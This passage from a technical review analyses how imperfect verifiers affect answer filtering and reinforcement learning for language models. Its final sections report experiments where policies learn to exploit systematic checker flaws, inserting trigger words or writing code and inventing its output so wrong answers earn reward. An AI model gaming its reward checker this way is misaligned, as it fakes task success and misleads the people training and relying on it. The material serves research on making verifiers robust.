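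Hard problems cause a different kind of error. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject correct answers when their own are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter.

### What an accepted answer is worth

Suppose the verifier in the maths example accepts 95% of correct answers from both generators. Youden's index is then 0.63 for the weaker generator and 0.12 for the stronger one. The table shows how often an accepted answer is correct, depending on how often the generator is right.

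| Wrong answers rejected | J | Generator right 10% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.63 | 25% | 75% | 96% |
| 17% | 0.12 | 11% | 53% | 91% |

In the second row, the verifier's acceptance provides almost no evidence that an answer is correct. It multiplies the odds of correctness by 0.95/0.83, or 1.14, compared with about 3 in the first row.

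Accepted answers can become more accurate even when the verifier gets worse, because the generator has improved, as in the example of Cobbe and colleagues' maths models. If the new generator is right 90% of the time instead of half the time, the share of accepted answers that are correct still rises from 75% to 91%. The verifier's decline matters more on problems that the new generator still often gets wrong, where a verifier would be most useful. In reinforcement learning, a low J also slows the policy's progress, as the next section explains.

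### When a larger verifier helps

Models that were better at solving problems were generally also better at judging answers. The relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty and levelled off on hard maths problems. In one group of hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the true negative rate) of around 0.7, which corresponds to a J of 0.4. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. A model that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle mistake in another model's or person's solution.

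Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters that keep only accepted answers. GPT-4o's advantage was smaller on the easiest and hardest problems, and it shrank as generators got stronger. The gap narrowed with strong generators because GPT-4o also accepted most of their wrong answers, and neither filter raised these generators' accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. On the reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of the strongest generator's wrong answers than GPT-4o did, though both rejected fewer than half.

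Filtering helped most with weak and medium generators. On maths problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

### Why Aletheia's verifiers lost so little

Aletheia's verifiers coped much better with stronger generators. The largest one's score, corrected for guessing, fell only from 82% to 76%.

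This is probably mainly because both of those test sets left out subtly wrong programs, whereas Zhou and colleagues didn't control how wrong their wrong answers were. On Aletheia's harder comparisons, where the wrong programs were nearly right, the same verifier scored only 51%, even with weaker generators.

Aletheia's verifiers were also told that exactly one program in each list was correct. A verifier that rates all of a strong generator's programs as likely to be correct will accept most of the wrong ones when it judges them one at a time. It may still rate the correct program slightly higher than the others, which is enough to pick it from a list.

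There is some evidence for this second explanation. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined the scores that 19 reward models gave to maths answers by Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger generator more often than from the smaller one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger generator's wrong answers more often, which is what one would expect by chance. The reward models gave the larger generator's answers higher scores overall, but were not noticeably worse at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones.

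A shift like this could also explain part of the fall from 68% to 17%. If a verifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a shift that raised the FPR from 0.32 to 0.83 would also raise a TPR of 0.95 to about 0.999. Zhou and colleagues did find TPRs close to 1 for strong generators. But we would need the verifier's scores to know how much of the fall came from a shift and how much from a loss of discrimination.

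A uniform shift in a judge's scores does no harm in GRPO, but if the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, the shift can make it accept every sample in a group, which leaves no training signal. A strong generator may therefore be better trained on the judge's probability of answering "correct" than on its verdict.

The two studies also differ in other ways. Aletheia's verifiers were trained to verify, while Zhou and colleagues only prompted theirs. Aletheia's weaker and stronger generators also came from the same model families, so the difference in ability was probably smaller than the one between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. Neither study followed a policy through training. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for individual reasoning steps that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on, but they say that nobody has directly measured how much tests on fixed outputs understate the false positives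 a policy can exploit.

### Stronger generators also get past more tests

The best measurements on code use test suites as verifiers. Iyengar used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier for programs by 17 generators, and the expanded tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Ranking the generators by false positive rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by ability, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 for ten generators on MBPP, and the two rankings matched for three generators checked with the public tests for CodeContests. The programs came from older public collections, so we can't infer the rates for current models from these figures.

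A weak model's wrong program often fails on ordinary inputs, so almost any test will catch it. A strong model's wrong program is more likely to fail only on unusual inputs that a small test suite leaves out. A verifier that runs the code can therefore still accept wrong programs, and a pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust to make it stricter.

Some of the apparent false positives may be correct programs. Problem statements don't always specify what should happen in unusual cases, and the expanded tests may accept only one interpretation. Gupta and Joshi cite an inspection of MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed the expanded ones, in which only about half turned out to be wrong.

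An earlier study seems to contradict Iyengar. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, reported that weaker models produce more false positives on the same two benchmarks. But they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose that the tests accept every correct program and that each generator writes 1,000 programs:

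- A weak generator is right 10% of the time, and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs. They accept 100 correct programs and about 14 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong.
- A strong generator is right 87% of the time, and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs. They accept 870 correct programs and about 40 wrong ones, so only 4% of the accepted programs are wrong.

### The ceiling on resampling

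A natural way to use a verifier is to keep sampling from the generator until the verifier accepts an output. Stroebl and colleagues showed on coding tasks that there is a limit to how well this works, however much computation one uses.

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The verifier has a TPR of $t$ and an FPR of $f$ on this problem. An attempt ends in one of three ways. The verifier accepts a correct program with probability $tp$, accepts a wrong one with probability $f(1-p)$, or rejects the program, in which case we start again from the same position. If $S$ is the probability of ending up with a correct program, then

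$$S = tp + \big(1 - tp - f(1-p)\big)S$$

and therefore

$$S = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{f}{t}}$$

This is the same as the chance that an accepted program is correct. If we stop after $N$ attempts, Iyengar gives the probability of success as

$$S_N = S\,\big(1 - (1-a)^N\big), \qquad a = tp + f(1-p)$$

where $a$ is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. More attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. They can't improve the mix of correct and wrong programs among those it accepts, which depends only on $p$ and the ratio $f/t$. In the maths example, with a generator that is right half the time and a verifier that rejects 17% of wrong answers, the ceiling is 53.4%. Two attempts already reach 52.7%.

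In Stroebl and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, about 58% of the problems are easy for the model and the other 42% are hard. It solves the easy ones 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so the ceiling on the accuracy of accepted programs is 96% for the easy problems and 37% for the hard ones.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted |
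|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% |

Going from two attempts to an unlimited number adds about 7 percentage points of correct programs and 11 of wrong ones, because most problems still unsolved after two attempts are hard. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, stopping after two attempts is best. In tests with real samples, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models tested.

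Resampling therefore can't always make up for a weaker generator. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's test-passing programs, no amount of resampling will bring the weak model up to the strong model's accuracy. This was true of several models in the study when compared with GPT-4o.

False rejections look less serious in the formula, since a low $f$ and more attempts can offset a low $t$. Stroebl and colleagues recognised that a verifier might reject every correct solution to a problem, but weren't sure that this happened in practice. It does happen when models write the tests. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that such test suites accepted only 4% to 44% of correct programs, though the programs they accepted were almost always correct. Of 164 suites written by a 14-billion-parameter model, 115 ran properly but had wrong expected outputs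 and another 15 crashed, so more sampling can't get a correct program past them.

Asking more judges helps only if it lowers $f/t$, the ratio of the acceptance rate for wrong answers to the rate for correct ones. Iyengar tested this with eight judges on maths answers by a 70-billion-parameter model. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct answers by 3%, so $f/t$ rose slightly. On difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. This raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidate answers.

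### How the strictest threshold sets the limit

A verifier that gives scores has another option, which is to raise the threshold for acceptance. This lowers both the FPR and the TPR, and the ceiling rises if the FPR falls faster. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how far this can go. They use the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold changes. Near the strictest end of a smooth curve that starts at the origin, the TPR is roughly the FPR times the curve's initial slope $m$. Substituting $t = mf$ into the formula for the ceiling gives

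$$S_{\text{limit}} = \frac{mp}{mp + 1 - p}$$

For a problem that the generator solves 10% of the time, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 50%, and a limit of 90% requires a slope of 81. The limit is 100% only if some correct programs score higher than every wrong one. Best-of-N has the same limit as N grows, because the program it picks comes from the top of the scores. The limit therefore stays low if the verifier scores a few wrong programs above almost all correct ones, even if it handles all other programs well.

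Experiments with few samples may not show how accurate a verifier will eventually become. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy by $p(1-p)(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$, which depends on the whole ROC curve through its AUC, while the eventual limit depends only on one corner of the curve. Dorner and colleagues proved that results at low N are compatible with very different limits. Even if the curve is concave, no amount of low-N data can rule out that a verifier that does well at first will eventually reach perfect accuracy. In their experiment with school maths problems, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few samples, but a noticeable gap opened as the number of samples grew, so a small verifier that matches a large one at best-of-four may fall behind at best-of-64.

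The same limit appears in an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Dorner and colleagues considered a policy that earns 1 for each accepted answer and pays a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy gives only accepted answers, in the same proportions as the initial policy did, so it is no more accurate than resampling. With the verifier that rejects 17% of wrong answers, a policy that starts out solving a problem half the time would end up earning a perfect reward but solving the problem only 53% of the time.

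## How much random verifier error reinforcement learning tolerates

The policy at the end of the last section earned a perfect reward while solving the problem only 53% of the time. That assumed a verifier that always gives the same program the same verdict, so a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. If the verifier instead errs at random on each check, with fixed probabilities, no wrong program passes reliably, and correct programs earn more on average as long as the verifier accepts them more often than wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that such errors slow learning but don't lower the accuracy it eventually reaches.

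### Why J sets the speed of learning

Let $w$ be the probability that the policy's next program for some problem is wrong. The average reward is

$$q = (1-w)\,\text{TPR} + w\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jw$$

where J is Youden's index. Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, GRPO subtracts $q$ from each reward and divides by $\sigma$. A correct program earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so their expected advantages are

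$$\frac{\text{TPR} - q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jw}{\sigma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-w)}{\sigma}$$

The gap between them is $J/\sigma$. To see what this does to the policy, Rad and colleagues reduce it to a single number, the log-odds of writing a wrong program. An update changes the log-odds in proportion to the gap times $w(1-w)$, because the policy learns most when it writes both kinds of program. A change in the log-odds then changes $w$ itself by a further factor of $w(1-w)$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the result is

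$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2$$

J is the only factor on the right whose sign can change, so its sign determines whether wrong programs become rarer or more common. If J is positive, wrong programs become steadily rarer and accuracy approaches 100%. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, wrong programs come to dominate. A problem that the policy never solves stays unsolved whatever J is, because there is no correct program to reinforce.

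Integrating the equation gives the time needed to bring a problem from 10% correct to 90% correct. Learning takes 1.4 times as long with a verifier that accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones (J = 0.8) as with a perfect one. It takes 3.0 times as long with a verifier that accepts 70% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones (J = 0.4). Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb, that learning time grows as 1/J, would give 1.25 and 2.5. The rule slightly underestimates the time because errors also increase $\sigma$ when correct programs are rare or very common, which shrinks the gap further.

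### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO, using eight programs per group. They ran real tests and then randomly changed some verdicts, separately for each program. They trained the model five times in each setting, making two passes through the data each time. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

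| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Share of execution gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | 23% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | 8% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | below zero |

Learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted, but at J = −0.1 the model lost nearly all of its ability in two passes, although the decline should have been slow. The researchers suspect that the true J was lower because programs cut off at the length limit automatically got zero reward. The runs also ended too early to show whether noisy training would have caught up, so they support the claim about speed better than the claim about the final result.

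At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast the last few errors disappear late in training, but under their formula this stage is faster when there are no false negatives, which would favour the verifier with false positives. The $\sigma$ in the equation explains the result better. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of programs, and the one with only false positives accepts 74%. The low acceptance rate makes $\sigma$ smaller for the first verifier, so its gap $J/\sigma$ is 2.3 times as large as the second's. The difference is smaller in real groups of eight, because many of the first verifier's groups contain no accepted program. Averaged over all possible groups, its gap is about 1.25 times as large.

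When the policy usually succeeds, the same argument predicts that false negatives do more damage, since rejections are then the rare and informative verdicts. The other evidence is mixed, perhaps for this reason. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which false negatives did more damage. That experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that many current models mostly get right. So even when errors are random, one type may not always be worse than the other.

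### Flipping rewards for an 8-billion-parameter policy

The most detailed experiment on random verifier errors in code generation is by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, sampling a group of 16 programs for each problem, and evaluated it on 90 others. Each problem has three tests, and a program's reward is the share it passes. In the main experiment, they flipped every test result in a group with probability $p$. They redrew the noise each time a problem came up.

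The table shows the average validation score late in training, measured with the real tests. The untrained model scored 0.487. With this kind of noise, J is $1 - 2p$.

| Groups flipped | J | Score | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
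| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

On average, flipping a fifth of all groups lowered the score by less than a point. At 40% the loss was large, and at 50% the results varied so much between runs that the interval extends past any possible score. At 40%, the share of problems that the policy could solve in a single attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6% at its peak, but the share it could solve within 16 attempts didn't fall.

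The results are weaker than the title suggests. With 20% of groups flipped, the true loss could be almost 3 points, and the intervals reflect only variation between the three to six training runs per setting, not the choice of 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues say they don't establish what verifier accuracy is sufficient. The reward is also a problem, because a response without a proper code block got −0.25 regardless of the noise. The policy could therefore learn to finish its answers in the right format however unreliable the tests were, and the researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from that.

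These losses are still much smaller than those in the 3-billion-parameter experiment, where training with a J of 0.7 lost about a quarter of the gain from execution. Here, training with a J of 0.6 lost less than 2%. One likely reason is that the policy saw each problem more often. With 48 problems per step, 260 steps amount to about 33 passes through the 374 problems, compared with two passes for Rad and colleagues. If errors only slow learning down, a policy with that much training has time to catch up, and because the noise is redrawn, errors on any one problem tend to average out.

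### Why flipping whole groups does so little harm

The other likely reason is the kind of noise. Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If the correct advantages are the list $A$, the policy trains on $A$ with probability $1-p$ and on $-A$ with probability $p$, so the average is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

The expected update points in the right direction for any $p$ below 0.5, and is just smaller. In the earlier example of a group of eight with two correct programs, flipping 20% of groups reduces the average advantage from +1.73 to +1.04 for the correct programs and from −0.58 to −0.35 for the wrong ones. (This holds for a single update. GRPO usually limits how far the policy can move on one batch of programs, and once it reaches that limit, the simple scaling breaks down.)

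Plesner and colleagues also tried three finer kinds of noise, each at a rate of 10%. These are the scores at the last common checkpoint, including those for a second policy, GLM4 9B.

| What the noise inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
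| One test result for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping the results of single programs lowered the score by 2 points for Qwen and 5 for GLM, although most of these settings had only one or two runs. A program's average reward is the same under all four kinds of noise, but their effects differ because GRPO rescales each group after the flips.

This is clearest in groups where every program fails. If the noise inverts the whole group, all 16 programs appear to pass, but their rewards are still equal, so the policy correctly learns nothing. If the noise flips each program's result independently, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 appears to pass. When exactly one does, it gets an advantage of +3.87, although it is no better than the others. These undeserved advantages cancel out in the long run, but they make every update noisier. Groups in which every program is correct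 have the same problem in reverse.

On hard problems, errors on single programs also weaken the useful signal more than errors that flip whole groups. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, flipping every verdict in 10% of groups keeps 80% of the expected gap between correct and wrong programs. Flipping the verdicts on 10% of single programs keeps only about 50%, according to the formula for large groups, because the false positives increase $\sigma$.

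A small reward model is more likely to misjudge individual programs than to reverse its judgment of every program written for a problem. The losses from single-program flips are therefore a better guide to such a verifier than the main result, but the researchers tested these flips only at a rate of 10%.

Noise tolerance also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

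### Studies that found larger losses

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies the effect of wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems after replacing some or all of the reference answers with wrong answers written by the same model. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. They also corrected 600 database-query problems by hand, 62% of which had contained errors. Models trained on the original versions scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones.

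A wrong reference differs from a random flip mainly because it stays wrong. Every time the problem comes up, the verifier rejects the correct answer and accepts the same wrong one, so J is negative for that problem even if its average is high. Repeated training on the problem then makes the policy worse at it. The wrong answer is also one that the policy already tends to give. With entirely wrong references, the policy's average reward was 149% higher than with correct ones. Zhu and Kang reject random flips as a model of real errors because most verifiers in use follow fixed rules and repeat their mistakes.

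"Destructive" fairly describes the results on database queries, but the maths results don't show that fixed errors always do more harm than random ones. With half of the references wrong, accuracy was still within about 3 to 7 points of clean training, whereas Plesner and colleagues' policy lost most of its ability when half of the groups were flipped at random. The correct half of the references still provide a perfect signal, but random flips at that rate leave no reliable signal on any problem. The maths results may understate the harm from fixed errors, because this model improves a good deal from learning to format its answers correctly. Training on entirely wrong references worked about as well as rewarding the format alone.

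*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) reports losses that are harder to explain, because the verifier errors were random. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 74.3% to 69.4% on GSM8K, and a 4-billion-parameter one fell from 52.2% to 39.5% on harder maths problems. In the worst case, with false positive and false negative rates of 40% and 50%, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 30.7 points. But a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost less than 2 points, even at rates of 30% and 40%.

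Several differences in the set-up probably contributed:

- The errors struck single programs, which did more harm than group flips in Plesner and colleagues' experiment.
- Groups had only five programs, so one wrong verdict had more influence on the average.
- Most runs did not use ratio clipping, the usual limit on how far the policy can move on one batch. In a short test with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, standard clipping raised the noisy scores by 6 to 7 points. There was no noise-free run in that test, so clipping may simply help in general.

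Arunkumar and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain access-control decisions, also conclude that noise tolerance depends partly on how robust the optimizer is. They used a different safeguard, capping the size of each gradient. An earlier version without the cap was unstable, and its results depended on the random seed.

Gupta and Joshi also point to the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward its starting point. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this, and Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add a penalty to their theory. So the claim that noise only slows learning is true only without a penalty.

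The penalty, however, seems too weak to matter much here. In the version of GRPO used in most of these runs, training can raise the log-odds of a correct answer by at most J divided by the penalty's strength, which was 0.01. Even with a J of 0.1, that limit is 10, enough to take a problem from 1% correct to over 99%. The policies were far below that limit, so the ten passes of training and the noisy updates are more plausible causes than the penalty. None of these factors explains why one Llama model lost far more than another, which lost little.

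### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, one can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. El Mansouri and colleagues adapt a formula from supervised learning. If $\tilde r$ is the verifier's verdict (1 or 0), the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An accepted program gets a reward of 1.4 and a rejected one gets −0.6. A correct program averages 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, exactly as with perfect tests. Any single reward is still unreliable, and the smaller J is, the more the rewards vary around the right average.

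Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction completely because it rescales the rewards within each group. The researchers offer two ways to avoid this. One is to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation the true rewards would have had. The other is to use Dr. GRPO, a version of the algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

With Dr. GRPO, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, because the false positive rate cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average reward. The corrected run therefore favours the same programs as the uncorrected one, but with a stronger reward signal relative to the KL penalty. The correction doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. A good control would be an uncorrected run with a weaker KL penalty or retuned settings, but the published comparisons don't include one.

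For code, El Mansouri and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model on APPS, a set of programming problems. It accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of correct ones, for a J of 0.24. With the correction, a 0.6-billion-parameter policy improved from 9.01% to 10.50%, and a 1-billion-parameter policy from 8.55% to 8.68%. The reward model was at least seven times the size of either policy, so this experiment doesn't test whether a small verifier can supervise a larger generator. Without a score for training on real tests, we also can't calculate the share of execution gain recovered.

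Even the larger of these gains could be chance. In one of the maths experiments, the score fell from 76.5% to 72.8% when the plain correction was applied to ordinary GRPO, where it should have no effect. If two equivalent methods can differ by 3.7 points, a 1.5-point difference between single runs is weak evidence of an improvement. The gains on maths were more consistent and often larger, reaching 6.7 points with real reward models.

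The method also needs labeled programs to measure the two error rates. The researchers set aside 20% of each dataset, took correct solutions and broke half of them, for example by adding bugs. For APPS, this gives about 445 correct and 445 broken programs. When J is as low as 0.24, their bound guarantees only that the estimate of J is within 59% of the true value. Getting within 20% would take about 3,900 programs of each kind. Planted bugs may also be easier or harder to spot than the policy's own mistakes, and the error rates can change as the policy improves.

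Gupta and Joshi describe a variant by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. On maths problems where the main verifier rejected certain answer formats, the variant raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. Zhu and Kang tested this variant with the true error rates on their fixed wrong references, but it did no better than ordinary GRPO. A single pair of rates can't describe a verifier that is always right on some problems and always wrong on others.

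## Verifier errors that the generator can learn to exploit

A trained verifier's mistakes usually depend on features of the program. If it accepts a wrong program because the code is long and full of comments, it will probably accept similar wrong programs, on this problem and others. Because these errors are systematic, the generator can learn to produce the features that trigger them.

When a verifier's errors are systematic, its false positive rate depends on the fraction of the policy's wrong programs that have the triggering feature. Training can change that fraction, whereas the false positive rate from random errors stays the same throughout training. Suppose a verifier's only mistake is to accept every program with a certain feature, and 5% of the policy's wrong programs have it. J is then 0.95. If the policy learns to put the feature in every program, the same verifier accepts everything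 and J falls to zero.

### Planted errors in arithmetic rewards

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a simple checker can grade without error. They added one kind of mistake at a time to the checker and trained two models against it, using a close relative of GRPO. Each run lasted 500 steps and never repeated a question. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums.

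| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No mistakes | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
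| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic rejections mostly just delayed learning. The policy stopped writing answers in the rejected format, and from then on the checker's verdicts were right. This worked even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that the language detector misclassified, and both went on to improve. (A delay can still be costly if training ends first, as OLMo's 84.6% suggests. And if a verifier rejects everything in some domain, the policy has no way around it and learns nothing there.)

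Systematically accepting certain wrong answers did lasting damage to training. When the checker accepted answers within 10% of the right one, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every answer earned the full reward, so the advantages were close to zero and the policy stopped improving. Accepting "Certainly" also made training stall. The stalled Qwen policy could still solve 90.0% of the sums within 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training, so it kept the ability to solve them but never became reliable. Some of its improvement may not reflect better arithmetic, because sampling the untrained model less randomly raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

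With "python", the policy lost nearly all of its ability.

### Why one word stalls training and another ruins it

Rewarding a word could change how the model solved the problem as well as how it worded the answer. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output, since it couldn't run code. In one example, the right answer was 79.637 and the model gave −33.054. The checker accepted such answers, so training didn't push the policy back toward careful arithmetic.

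Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of sampled answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would get from a perfect checker. A positive $C$ means answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. Suppose one of four answers to a question is correct. The correct answer has a true advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. $C$ is then +0.58 if the trigger appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong answers.

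The researchers then trained about 60 more OLMo models, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. These four show the main patterns.

| Phrase | Share of untrained model's answers | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

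A model naturally writes "to the result" when it explains an addition, so rewarding the phrase reinforced a useful habit. Training stalled at a fairly high score. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained on it eventually repeated the prompt and never gave an answer. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rarer, and the model learned not to use it.

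The difference between those last two phrases probably depends on whether the policy learns the phrase or the arithmetic first. An answer with the phrase always earns 1, while other answers earn 1 only if they are correct. Using the phrase therefore raises the expected reward by 0.8 when the policy gets 20% of sums right, but by only 0.1 when it gets 90% right. With four answers per question, a phrase that appears in 5.9% of answers would turn up in about 22% of groups, and one that appears in 12.8% would turn up in about 42%. The policy may therefore learn the arithmetic before it learns a rare phrase, and then have little to gain from the phrase.

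By the same reasoning, a verifier that makes the error only some of the time should do less harm, and it did. When the checker accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error at all. An answer with the trigger received an average reward of 0.5, while a correct answer still received 1.

### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

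Of the three checkers, the one with the highest initial J did the most harm. It accepted the phrase "reason step by", which the untrained OLMo model used in 12.8% of its answers, so it initially let through at most about 15% of wrong answers. Its J was about 0.85, but training with it ruined the policy. The checker that accepted a random half of wrong answers had a J of 0.5, and the policy trained with it reached 87.4%. The checker that rejected English started with a J close to zero, yet the policies trained with it still learned.

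Making a checker stricter can make the outcome worse. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that tolerated small errors so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the final policies were worse, especially OLMo's. This is likely because errors on both sides roughly cancel out, while a one-sided tolerance rewards answers that are consistently too high or too low.

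The damage also depends on the generator. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. But it did worse than the main models with "Certainly", and it collapsed when the checker accepted near misses, unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%. A verifier that was safe for training one generator may therefore be unsafe for another.

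The main results held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, so larger policies aren't necessarily immune. But each checker had a simple planted flaw, whereas a real verifier probably has many weaker biases that interact.

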